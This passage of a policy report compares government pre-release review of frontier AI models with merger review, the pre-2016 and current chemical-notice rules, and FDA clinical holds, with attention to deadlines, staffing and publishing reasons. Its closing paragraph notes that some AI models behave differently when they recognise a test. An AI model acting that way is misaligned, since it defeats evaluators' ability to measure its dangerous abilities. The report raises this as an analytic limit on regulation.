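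Public information about the framework comes mainly from the executive order. The framework should set rules for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. The threshold for coverage is classified. Officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", and a developer that has not seen it cannot plan around it.

More than 25 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers because officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document and learn the legal authority behind it.

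The government has good reason to keep its tests secret. Attackers could learn from published tests what it checks and what it misses, and developers might train their models to do well on known questions. But these reasons don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a developer can contest it. The rules for reviewing HSR filings are public, even though the filings are confidential.

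In late September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed further commitments on independent audits and internal controls. Trump called them "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### What the episodes say about voluntary review

Anthropic and OpenAI both let the government test their models before release, though no law required it. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models in late June. It was much harder to get companies to keep a finished model off the market voluntarily. Anthropic refused until it received a legal order, then complied within hours. OpenAI agreed, but only after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Both companies might have refused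 a request with no threat behind it.

Testing before release also did not prevent the conflict over Fable. Officials had weeks to examine its safeguards, but they had no published standard for an acceptable bypass and no formal deadline for objecting. Anthropic could reasonably think it had finished answering the government's questions when it launched the model.

The table compares the two restrictions with an ordinary merger review.

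| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Merger under the HSR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control letter | None; OpenAI agreed to a request | Statute |
| Start of the restriction | Three days after release | At launch | Before the deal closes |
| Deadline | None | None | 30 days, unless an agency issues a second request |
| Actual length | 19 days until Fable returned to the public | 13 days until public launch | 30 days or less for most deals |
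| What ended it | A decision by the Commerce Department | Officials' agreement, in practice | Silence is enough |
| How to contest it | Apply for a licence or sue the department | No formal decision to appeal | Make the agency persuade a judge |

Both restrictions were shorter than a standard HSR wait, so their length alone is a weak complaint. The larger problem for the companies was not knowing the length in advance. On 26 June OpenAI could tell customers only that it hoped for a broad release in "the coming weeks". Other reviews may not be as quick, because cabinet members and senior White House staff handled these cases personally, which they could not do for every model.

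Anthropic also had little prospect of a quick appeal. Congress has largely exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so a challenger has to make a narrower argument, such as that officials exceeded their powers. The executive order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Anthropic settled the matter by negotiating with the department that had imposed the restriction.

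### What HSR rules would have changed

A fixed deadline would have mattered most for GPT-5.6. If OpenAI's first preview to officials had counted as a complete filing, a 30-day wait would have ended at about the time of the limited launch on 26 June. The government would then have had to open a deep review or let OpenAI sell the model to anyone. The public might have had it almost two weeks sooner. But that preview may have lacked the final version and test results that a filing needs. The wait would then have started later and might have lasted beyond 9 July.

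The HSR practice of assigning each case to one agency would also have helped. At least two White House offices took part in the GPT-5.6 case, along with CAISI and Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. With no deadline, any disagreement among them would have delayed OpenAI without putting time pressure on the government.

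For Fable, a deadline would have changed less because the concern arose after launch. An AI regulator with powers like those of the antitrust agencies could have acted on 12 June, but only with a judge's order. The 14-day emergency order described earlier would have covered the immediate danger until it expired on 26 June. To keep Fable offline for the remaining days, the government would have had to show the court that the bypass gave attackers something other models did not, which would probably have been difficult on the public evidence.

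A waiting period before release, with outside testers, might have prevented the emergency. If Amazon's researchers had found the bypass during that period, Anthropic could have trained the new classifier before anyone relied on the model. But the right people would have had to test the model in time, and weeks of testing by the government and others had not prevented the dispute.

These rules would also have left the government weaker if the danger had been as great as it feared. With only a merger-style procedure, officials would have needed a court order on a Friday evening, and the judge would have had no legal test for deciding whether a model was dangerous. The export control letter took Fable offline in under five hours. A statute that replaced such letters would need an emergency power that works about as fast, expires soon, and is subject to review by a judge.

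## When the regulator cannot keep up

Senior officials handled the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases personally, but a permanent notify-and-wait rule would send a steady flow of filings to an ordinary government office, which might have too few people to read them.

### A short look at many deals, a long look at few

The antitrust agencies can run the HSR process with a small staff because they spend little time on most filings. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2024*, the agencies opened an initial investigation into 184 of 1,973 eligible deals and issued second requests in 59.

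Suppose a first look takes one working day and a full investigation takes 1,000, both purely illustrative figures. With 200 working days a year, ten people could read all 1,973 filings, and 295 could investigate the 59 deals that received second requests. Investigating every deal would take almost 10,000 people. The whole FTC had 1,292 employees that year, including those who work on consumer protection.

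Clearance by silence also saves work at the end of a review, because the agency does not have to write a decision on a harmless deal or defend that decision in court. But outsiders cannot tell whether an official studied the deal and found it harmless or had doubts and ran out of time. The second case becomes more common as filings outgrow the staff.

When a licensing agency has too few reviewers, a visible queue forms, and the companies in it have a reason to press Congress for more staff. Companies lack that reason under a notify-and-wait rule because there is no queue, and a company with something to hide benefits from the shortage.

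Early termination of the waiting period used to give outsiders some information, because an official had to decide on it and the agencies published each one. *Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (FTC, 2021) noted that half of all reportable deals had received it. Outsiders lost this information in 2021, when the agencies faced their largest surge of filings in years.

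### The merger surge of 2021

The table combines the agencies' annual figures with the FTC's staff numbers. Federal fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal year 2021 started in October 2020.

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests (FTC + Justice Department) | Early terminations granted, out of requests | FTC staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,089 | 61 (30 + 31) | 1,107 of 1,507 | 1,101 |
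| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 (23 + 25) | 861 of 1,133 | 1,128 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 (43 + 23) | 417 of 2,124 | 1,123 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 (25 + 22) | 5 of 1,345 | 1,119 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 (26 + 11) | 0 of 780 | 1,217 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 (30 + 29) | 3 of 858 | 1,292 |

Filings more than doubled between 2020 and 2021. Part of that was a recovery from the pandemic, since companies had reported only 57 deals in May 2020, against 191 a year earlier. Filings in 2021 were still 69% higher than in 2019. FTC staff numbers barely changed, though they cover the whole agency and only roughly indicate how many people reviewed mergers.

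From 2015 to 2020 the agencies issued second requests in 2.7% of eligible deals. At that rate they would have issued about 177 across 2021 and 2022, but they issued 113. The shortfall of 64 does not necessarily mean that harmful mergers escaped closer review. Phillips and Wilson asked how many of the new filings were for mergers, since companies also have to file for some purchases of minority stakes.

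The FTC issued 43 second requests in 2021, almost twice as many as the year before, while the Justice Department issued slightly fewer than before. Phillips and Wilson praised the department for handling the same surge within the statutory deadlines. But because a deal clears if the agency does nothing before the waiting period ends, an agency can always meet its deadlines by investigating a smaller share of deals. Meeting them is therefore poor evidence that the department was coping.

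### Suspending early termination

On 4 February 2021 the FTC, with the Justice Department's support, suspended early termination. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, attributed the suspension to an unprecedented volume of filings during a change of leadership and a pandemic, according to Competition Policy International (2022). The FTC called it temporary, but it lasted four years.

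The workload explains why the agencies suspended early termination better than it explains why the suspension lasted. In fiscal year 2023 companies reported fewer deals than in any year from 2016 to 2019, yet the agencies granted no early terminations. Before the surge they had granted about 78% of requests. At that rate, roughly 2,300 more deals filed from 2022 to 2024 could have closed early. The suspension saved some staff time, but it delayed harmless deals and did nothing to stop harmful ones.

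Early termination returned in February 2025, but the agencies granted only 29% of requests that fiscal year, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back*. The figure is low partly because early termination was still suspended when the fiscal year began. CEI's *Messy merger math and the congressional fix* quotes a warning that staff cuts at the agencies could keep early termination a low priority. FTC staff fell to 1,225 in 2025, and the agency's appropriation fell from $425.7 million to $383.6 million the next year.

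### Letters that said the review was unfinished

In August 2021 the FTC (2021) announced that a "tidal wave" of filings was straining its ability to investigate deals before the deadline. It had begun sending companies a standard letter when it could not finish in time. The letter told them that the investigation remained open, that the FTC might later find the deal unlawful, and that closing was at their own risk. WilmerHale's *The FTC's New "Warning Letter" in Merger Reviews* (2021) says staff would send the letter before the initial waiting period ended if they saw a possible concern.

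The letters gave the FTC no new power, because it could already challenge a merger after clearance. They did tell recipients that the FTC's silence would not mean it was satisfied, so a letter could reveal that a review was unfinished. But the absence of a letter did not confirm that a review was finished, because the FTC also said that companies without one should not assume their deals were lawful.

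Commissioner Wilson objected that the letters would leave companies that had followed the rules under a permanent "Sword of Damocles". That burden is real, since a buyer may hesitate to combine two businesses that a court could later separate. The letters protected the public only if the FTC went back and reviewed the deals, which a busy agency has little time to do.

An AI regulator could send similar letters about hosted models. A developer that received one might monitor its customers more closely, and could still withdraw the model if the regulator later found a problem. A letter would be almost useless for published weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them.

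### What caused the trouble

FTC officials disagreed about whether workload was to blame. Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Slaughter wrote that the merger boom, scarce resources and strict deadlines had left some worrying deals with "a more cursory review than they warrant". This is the best direct evidence that overload weakened merger review because it comes from the people who ran the agency, although they were also asking for changes to the law.

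Phillips and Wilson, the commission's two Republicans, blamed its new leaders. They argued that the FTC had broadened its second requests and started to worry about deals it would previously have ignored, so reviews took longer. They also pointed out that FTC merger challenges fell from 28 in fiscal year 2020 to 15 in 2021, and that most of the 15 came before President Biden took office.

The fall in challenges is weak evidence for either side. A serious investigation often takes most of a year, so many deals from the surge could not have led to a lawsuit by September 2021. The change of leadership is a plausible cause of the fall, but so is the low number of mergers during the first months of the pandemic, which left fewer deals to challenge a year later.

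One case supports the commissioners' view that overload was not the only problem. In May 2021, 7-Eleven's parent company bought nearly 4,000 petrol stations from Marathon after a long review. Phillips and Wilson said they had reason to believe that hundreds of overlaps between these stations and the buyer's own were illegal. The FTC had finished much of the work but neither sued nor accepted a settlement before the companies closed the deal. The commissioners could not agree on what to do, and more investigators would not have resolved that disagreement.

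### Does enforcement fall when workload rises?

*The 2010 HMGs Ten Years Later* (Salop and Scott Morton, 2020) shows that from 2010 to 2018, the number of reported deals ranged from under 1,300 to over 2,000 a year, but second requests stayed between 42 and 55. Agency budgets fell by about 30% relative to merger activity after 2011. The paper also reports that the agencies prevailed in more than 35 contested court cases from 2012 to 2018 and lost three. An agency with time to spare would probably have brought more doubtful cases and lost more of them.

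Salop and Scott Morton conclude that the agencies investigate only the most worrying mergers and let some harmful ones through. They think this also misleads judges, because courts see only extreme cases and may treat those as the legal standard. But as with the 2021 surge, the additional deals may have been harmless. The FTC budget they use also covers consumer protection.

Staff cuts show the effect of limited capacity more clearly than rising filings do. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) reports that after the Justice Department closed four of its seven antitrust field offices in 2013, antitrust cases fell sharply in the 23 affected states and territories but did not follow the same pattern elsewhere. The department closed the offices to save money, so local business conditions are an unlikely explanation. The result shows that enforcement depends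 on staff, but it doesn't show how merger reviewers respond to a surge in filings, because the offices mainly prosecuted crimes such as price-fixing, for which companies do not file notices.

Companies may also create the overload themselves. *Spamming the regulator* (2023) studied all complex EU merger cases from 2005 to 2020 and found evidence that companies had learned to put reviewers under procedural pressure, which may win them clearances they do not deserve. An AI developer could answer a simple question about its safeguards with 10,000 pages of test records a week before the deadline. The page limits proposed earlier for a deep review would make this harder.

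Monthly figures would test the link between workload and enforcement more directly. Companies reported 575 deals in November 2021 and 206 in February 2022. If similar deals were less likely to be investigated when filed in the busier month, overload would be the likely cause. None of these three works makes that comparison for US mergers. The evidence so far makes it likely that overload lets some harmful mergers through, but it does not show how many.

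Companies' reactions could increase the damage. Wollmann found that mergers between competitors rose sharply once companies no longer had to report them. Companies may react similarly if they have to file but know that nobody reads the filings.

### How many reviewers an AI rule would need

A simple formula gives the average number of specialists an AI regulator would need:

staff = filings × (screening days + share reviewed deeply × deep-review days) ÷ working days per person

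Suppose developers make 60 filings a year. Reading each one takes 10 days of staff time, and the 10% that go to deep review take another 400 days each. The average filing then takes 10 + 0.1 × 400 = 50 days, so 60 filings take 3,000 days. If each specialist works 200 days a year, the regulator needs 15 specialists. If updates also require filings and the number triples to 180, it needs 45.

These inputs are illustrative, and the share of filings that go to deep review matters as much as the number of filings, so the table also includes the 25% share suggested earlier. The costs are based on estimates from the think tank IFP, which puts the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. Allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing add about 30%.

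| Filings a year | Share going to deep review | Specialists needed | Approximate annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 11 | $5 million |
| 60 | 10% | 15 | $7 million |
| 60 | 25% | 33 | $15 million |
| 180 | 10% | 45 | $20 million |
| 180 | 25% | 99 | $45 million |

Even the largest of these offices would be small by federal standards, but it would need more staff than the average workload suggests because the work comes in bursts. A 60-day deep review contains about 43 working days, so a review requiring 400 person-days of work would need nine or ten people. Two reviews at once would need about 19, more than the entire staff of 15. If six deep reviews a year started at random times, two or more would be under way about a quarter of the time. Overlaps would be more common in practice because rival developers often launch models within weeks of each other. A staff of about 22 could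 run two deep reviews while continuing to read new filings.

Salop and Scott Morton recall the proverbial Texas Ranger who holds off a crowd with a single bullet because nobody wants to go first, but who fails if everyone moves together. A regulator that can manage only one deep review at a time has the same problem when several developers file in the same month.

The workload may also grow faster than the office. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models reviewers facing a growing volume of work. If the work grows by a rate *g* each year and capacity by a slower rate *h*, the reviewers fall behind after ln(*s*) ÷ [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)] years, where *s* is initial capacity divided by initial workload. An office with 22 staff that needs 15 on average starts with *s* at about 1.5. If filings grew by 50% a year and staff by 20%, it would fall behind in about 21 months. Doubling the initial staff to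 44 would extend that to almost five years.

Few companies can train frontier models, so filings may not grow that fast for long. Reviewers could also spend fewer days on each filing by using AI to run tests and search records, though someone would have to check the results. The model is most useful as a warning against permanently setting staff numbers in the year a law passes.

### What CAISI has

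CAISI would be the obvious office for this work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget at $11.0 million in fiscal year 2026 and the administration's request for 2027 at $28.0 million. IFP counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. At IFP's rates, $15 million would pay for about 33 specialists and their computing if they did nothing else.

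But CAISI has many other duties, such as writing standards, evaluating Chinese models and advising other agencies. IFP, which wants a larger CAISI, estimates that a minimal version able to do the tasks in the administration's AI plan would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. Neither estimate assumes a law that makes CAISI review every frontier model by a deadline. Some of the work would overlap, since CAISI needs tests for dangerous abilities with or without such a law.

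Besides its funding problems, CAISI has lacked stable leadership. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports that its director left in July 2026. In November CAISI still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which called the division "tiny". By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). An office in that position would struggle to persuade outsiders that its silence about a model reflected a technical judgement.

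CAISI's authority is weak too. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it had no statute of its own in June, when the House science committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). There is some support within the administration for expanding it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

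The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have authorised $100 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2029, enough for about 220 specialists at IFP's rates. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The draft would also have let CAISI pay experts more than the normal federal scale and charge a wider range of fees. But it gave CAISI a long list of duties, including twice-yearly meetings with industry and work on methods for detecting AI-generated content.

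The July text of the FRONTIER Act dropped CAISI and gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Critics objected that the bill created this office in a single line of its definitions section, with no authorised budget, no special hiring power and very limited fees. The office would still have had 180 days to write rules for developers' safety frameworks and for licensing outside verifiers. The Commerce Secretary alone would have chosen the under secretary, without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need.

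The criticism is largely fair, although Congress could fund the office later. Finding a leader and hiring the first experts could take most of the 180 days. If the bill had also included a notify-and-wait rule, the office would have had almost nobody to read the first filings.

### Paying for reviewers with filing fees

Filing fees can tie a regulator's income to its workload. In the example with 60 filings and 15 specialists, a fee of about $114,000 per filing would cover the cost. That is about 0.2% of the $56 million that the start-up described earlier spent renting chips. If a quarter of filings went to deep review, the fee would have to be about $250,000. Smaller developers could pay less than the average fee and larger ones more.

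The 2021 surge shows why fees alone are not enough. Merging companies paid a fee with each filing, but the FTC's staff did not grow as filings doubled. Congress sets the FTC's budget each year, and the fees mostly help pay for that budget instead of adding to it. The staff grew by almost 100 in 2023, after the surge had ended.

An AI law should let the regulator keep its fees and carry money over from quiet years to busy ones. A surge in filings would still be over before new recruits were ready, so the regulator should use this reserve to hire some extra reviewers in advance. They could build tests and re-examine older models when filings were few. The fee should be the same whether or not a deep review follows, so that the regulator has no financial reason to open one.

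### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could do much of the testing. If they did 300 of the 400 days of work in a deep review, the regulator would need six specialists instead of 15 for 60 filings, or 18 instead of 45 for 180. It would still have to decide what to test, check the results and judge whether to go to court.

Evaluators that developers choose and pay have a reason to report favorable results. The regulator could avoid this by choosing the evaluator itself and paying it from the filing fees. The regulator should also repeat a small sample of the tests, because an evaluator that expects no checks can save money by testing less.

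Skilled testers are in limited supply, however, and developers compete for the same people. When several models arrive together, the outside firms may be as busy as the regulator. Advance contracts for a set number of testing days would help. IFP also suggests borrowing staff from other agencies, though it regards this as a stopgap. For biological tests, the Energy Department already employs specialists whom CAISI would find hard to recruit.

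### Stopping or extending the clock

The regulator's 30-day clock should pause when a filing is incomplete, for example because a test result is missing, so that the developer that left the gap bears the delay. But a busy regulator might look for small gaps just to gain time, as can happen in chemical reviews. To prevent that, the regulator should have to list every gap within the five working days proposed earlier, and resume the clock where it stopped once the developer has filled them.

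When a filing is complete but the regulator is late, an extension is the more honest option. The law could let the regulator extend the initial wait once, by 15 days, if it gives written reasons. Having too many filings to review should count as a valid reason. If the law accepted only technical reasons, an overworked official would probably invent one, and Congress would not learn that the office was short of staff.

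Extensions help with a brief surge in filings but not with a lasting shortage of staff. If the staff can read five filings a month and six arrive, the backlog grows by one a month. An extra 15 days gives them time to read two or three more filings, so after about three months they start missing deadlines again. Repeated extensions would turn the rule into licensing. A limit on the share of filings the regulator may extend each year, perhaps a fifth, would force Congress to choose openly between hiring more reviewers and accepting less review.

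### Making silence informative

Publishing reasons would let outsiders see when reviewers were falling behind, though it would not add reviewers. After each release, the regulator could publish one page stating whether specialists had read the whole filing, which dangers they had checked, whether they had run any tests themselves and why they had not opened a deep review. If the deadline had passed before anyone finished, the regulator would have to say so instead. OpenAI's plan to let a model go ahead when CAISI misses its deadline would be less risky if customers knew the deadline had been missed.

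Without such a duty, outsiders learn little about merger review. Akin found that in the third quarter of 2025, second-request investigations most often ended with no agency statement. The FTC has published monthly filing counts since late 2020, but these don't measure how much of the resulting work the agencies do.

The statute would have to require the regulator to publish how far its review had gone. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had received instructions to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. According to ABC News, CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. The regulator could still keep its test questions and results secret.

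Officials will be reluctant to announce that a model was released unexamined, and some may describe a quick skim as a full review. Each year, an inspector from outside the office could compare what the office published about a random sample of reviews with the reviewers' working notes. If the notes for a "full" review consisted of a single email, Congress would know that the office needed more staff or different staff.

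## How silence from the regulator works for chemicals and drug trials

Clearance by silence is riskier in safety regulation than in merger review, because a the mistakes of an overworked safety regulator can kill people, whereas a bad merger may cost customers money. Two US safety regimes have used it. Congress abolished it for new chemicals in 2016 and required the regulator to decide every case, but it still applies to the first trials of a new drug in people.

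### New chemicals before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. The rule, in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices*, also covered uses that EPA had classed as significant and new. When the 90 days ended, the company could start production unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it.

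Each notice described the chemical, the planned volume, the intended uses and the likely exposure. Companies also had to submit any test data they already held, according to *Chemical Regulation*, a comparison of US, Canadian and European rules by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. But they had no general duty to test, so a company that ran no tests had no results to report, even if its chemical was hazardous.

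Most companies ran no safety tests, and EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data. EPA instead used computer models to predict a chemical's toxicity, which it defended as erring on the side of caution. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a separate study of EPA's programme, concluded that these reviews gave only "limited assurance" of finding risks before a chemical went on the market.

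EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts 40,151 premanufacture notices from 1979 onwards. EPA issued 1,729 consent orders, in which a company accepts conditions such as limits on use, and 1,557 separate rules on new uses. Companies withdrew another 2,082 notices when they expected EPA to act. Together these make up about 13% of the notices. For fiscal years 2013 to 2015 the figure is about 35%, though some of those rules probably concerned chemicals submitted in earlier years.

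### A finding for every chemical

The Lautenberg Act, which amended TSCA in June 2016, replaced a notify-and-wait rule with licensing. A company may now manufacture a new chemical only after EPA has made a finding about its risk and imposed any conditions the finding requires. If EPA misses the 90-day deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but it must still make a decision, and the company must wait for it.

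| | Before June 2016 | Since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of EPA's silence after 90 days | The company may manufacture | The company must wait |
| Notices on which EPA makes a formal finding | About 20% | All, unless the company withdraws |
| Notices that led to restrictions | About 13% since 1979, including withdrawals under pressure | 57% of findings up to April 2025 |
| Reviews finished within 90 days | No published figure, but EPA dropped about 80% of cases and let the chemicals go to market | About 8% of those completed from 2017 to May 2022 |
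| Staff of EPA's chemicals office | No comparable count | About 300 in 2018 and 305 in 2022 |

The 57% comes from EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, which records 1,801 findings. EPA allowed 777 chemicals or uses without restrictions and 1,001 with them. It issued orders keeping only 23 off the market, either outright or until the company supplied more information, and a federal appeals court later threw out nine of those orders. Companies withdrew another 466 notices, some perhaps to avoid a refusal. Even so, the new default has mostly led to conditions and delay, with very few bans.

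The two restriction rates are not strictly comparable. The earlier 13% includes chemicals with a rule on new uses, but EPA may now count such chemicals as unrestricted. The rate has also varied widely under the same statute. EPA restricted 78% of the chemicals and uses it decided on in fiscal year 2017 but only 23% in 2019. Prero, Culleen and colleagues put the 2025 figure at 84% in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*. The default forces officials to decide, but the policy at the time seems to determine how strict they are. None of these figures measures injuries, so they cannot show how much harm the change prevented.

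A written finding also gives opponents something to challenge. Under the old rule, the public would often have had no decision to contest. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two environmental groups sued in August 2026 over EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors.

### Default, staff or data

The sharp drop in on-time decisions is weaker evidence against making a regulator decide every case than it appears, because EPA was also short of staff and often received incomplete information. Either problem could have caused delays.

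About 50% more new cases needed an EPA finding in 2024 than in fiscal year 2015, before the 2016 change. EPA describes the change as a fivefold increase in workload, because it went from making findings on 20% of notices to making them on all. That overstates the increase in later years, because companies now file far fewer notices. EPA received 628 in fiscal year 2015, counting those for new uses and microorganisms, so 20% would have meant about 126 findings. In 2024 it received 192. EPA also had older cases to finish, and each finding may take more work than before.

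The 2016 default also applies to microorganisms, yet EPA finished about 82% of its microorganism reviews within 90 days from 2017 to May 2022, compared with 8% of its chemical reviews, based on the yearly figures in GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). EPA completed only about 25 microorganism reviews a year, and all but one of the 133 ended without restrictions, so these were easier cases. Still, they show that a regulator can have a duty to decide without building up a backlog.

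EPA had a severe shortage of specialists to review new chemicals. In June 2022 the division responsible had two human health assessors and hoped to reach about 11. The wider chemicals office had 305 staff but estimated that it needed 374. GAO partly blamed poor workforce planning. EPA agreed to improve its planning but replied that funding was the bigger problem, since Congress had kept the programme's budget roughly level for six years while adding to its duties. EPA OIG, the agency's internal watchdog, also found that EPA had too few staff to meet the deadlines and had collected less in fees than it had projected.

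Missing data made the shortage worse. When a company sends new information late, EPA often has to redo its risk assessment, which can add months. EPA says a change in planned production volume can be enough to require this, because it changes the estimates of how much of the chemical will escape into the environment. Of the 258 risk assessments EPA completed from October 2024 to March 2025, 80 (31%) were rework. Companies also cause some of the delay. Of 427 notices pending on 1 August 2025, 133 were waiting for a company to send information or sign an order, according to EPA.

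Nobody has measured how much of the delay each cause explains. Most likely, shortages of staff and data created most of the backlog, while the new default put the burden on companies, which had to wait. Under the old rule, the same two assessors would have let many more chemicals through unexamined.

### A deadline that rarely binds

EPA disputes that it missed most of its deadlines. Its regulations let a company "voluntarily" suspend the 90-day period, and EPA obtained a suspension in almost every late case. Companies have little reason to refuse, because they can no longer proceed if EPA says nothing by the deadline. These suspensions work much like timing agreements in merger review, except that merging companies can threaten to complete their deal.

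The statute also lets EPA formally extend a review by up to 90 days for good cause, but EPA must publish its reasons, and a company can challenge the extension in court. From 2016 to early 2023, EPA used this power once, after a government shutdown. Officials instead requested suspensions, which required no public explanation. An AI law that requires written reasons for an extension should therefore treat a suspension requested by the regulator as an extension too.

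The backlog remained on 28 May 2026, when 416 of 453 pending notices were past the 90-day deadline and 307 were more than a year old, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a page from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) gives a total of 571 submissions on 1 June, probably including exemption requests, down slightly from 584 in January. Prero and colleagues see some promise in the 18 notices that EPA both received and decided in fiscal year 2025, which took less than six months on average. But that group could not include any notice that took longer than a year.

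Delays in reviewing new chemicals can harm safety as well as business. Of the 19 manufacturers interviewed for GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 had experienced delays, and six said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. Companies sometimes design new chemicals to replace more dangerous ones. But an environmental group told GAO that speed is the wrong measure for a law meant to ensure thorough review.

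The evidence is mixed on whether a visible queue pushes Congress to hire more reviewers. Companies have complained loudly, but much of the pressure has been for a lighter law. A House draft from January 2026 would make it harder for EPA to ask for more time (Borst, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*, 2026). A Senate draft the next month would change the review process and extend EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). At a March hearing on that draft, Democrats said EPA lacked the staff to carry out any overhaul (Bloomberg Law, *Republicans Deride 'Burdensome' EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews*, 2026). The fee power was due to expire on 30 September, but Congress extended it through a stopgap budget law (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

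### The 30-day rule for drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug in people must first file an application with the FDA. It may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or stops one already under way.

Unlike a chemical notice before 2016, the application must contain safety data. The company has to submit results from animal and laboratory tests, an account of how it makes the drug, and a detailed plan for the trial. Under FDA regulations, the main grounds for holding an early trial are:

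- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to the participants;
- investigators who lack the training or experience to run the trial;
- a misleading or materially incomplete briefing document for those investigators;
- too little information for the FDA to assess the risk.

For larger, later trials, the FDA can also object that the design clearly cannot answer the question the trial is meant to answer.

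FDA can work with such a short review period because it can stop a trial for lack of information. A company therefore gains nothing by leaving a test out of its drug application. Under the old chemicals rule, by contrast, a missing test usually left EPA with less evidence on which to act.

Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, two FDA researchers, found that the agency put about 9% of new applications from 2013 on hold. That is almost four times the share of mergers that receive a second request, but the figure covers a single year and does not measure how many injuries the holds prevented.

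To get a hold lifted, the company must answer every problem the FDA identified. The FDA then has 30 days to reply. Although a trial may go ahead if the FDA says nothing at first, a trial on hold may not start or resume until the agency says so. The FDA can also impose a partial hold, for example by allowing low doses but not high ones.

A drug trial that goes ahead on the FDA's silence always has other safeguards. An institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, must approve the trial, and its silence does not count as approval. Participants give informed consent, and the first phase usually enrolls only 20 to 80 of them. The company must report unexpected serious reactions within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening, and the FDA can put the trial on hold at any time.

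Selling the drug requires FDA approval, the separate and stricter step described earlier. The agency aims to decide most standard applications within about ten months of accepting them for review, but if it misses that target, the drug stays off the market. The same drug can therefore be tested on a few dozen volunteers under a notify-and-wait rule, but needs a license before it is sold to what may be millions of patients.

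### What an AI rule could borrow

The drug rules suggest that a regulator's silence can reasonably permit a step that exposes few people, is closely observed, and can be stopped quickly. The nearest equivalent for AI is a hosted model offered to a small group of named customers. EPA similarly offers a 30-day review for chemicals that a company makes in quantities of no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. An AI law could let a developer start with a limited launch after 30 days of silence and require evidence from that launch before general release.

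In a drug trial, a dangerous drug mainly injures the volunteers who agreed to take it, so limiting their number limits the harm. An AI model differs because one customer could use it to attack thousands of people who never agreed to the risk. A cap on customers would therefore also need identity checks and working safeguards, and it would do little against theft of the model's weights.

If a step would expose everyone and could not be undone, the regulator's silence should mean it is forbidden when the necessary evidence is missing. Publishing a model's weights fits that description better than selling a drug, because a drug company can recall its product. But drug approval depends on trials that measure harm. Carpenter considers the need for such trials a major obstacle for AI, so a developer might never be able to satisfy a licensing office. A narrower rule would forbid publication until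 the developer had submitted every required test result, and the 90-day wait described earlier would start only then. If the results looked bad, the regulator would still have to act within the 90 days.

A short waiting period therefore works only if developers must test before filing and missing evidence counts against them. The law could copy the clinical hold. If the regulator named a missing test within the first 30 days, the developer could not release the model until the regulator confirmed that it had received an adequate result. To prevent the open-ended waits seen at EPA, the law should require the regulator to choose the test from a published list and judge the result by a fixed date. If the regulator missed that date, the developer could ask a court for a quick decision.

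Such a duty would give less assurance for AI than for drugs. Toxicologists have spent decades comparing animal results with what later happened to people. Tests for dangerous AI abilities are much newer. Their results depend on how hard the testers try, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a complete filing could still miss a dangerous ability.

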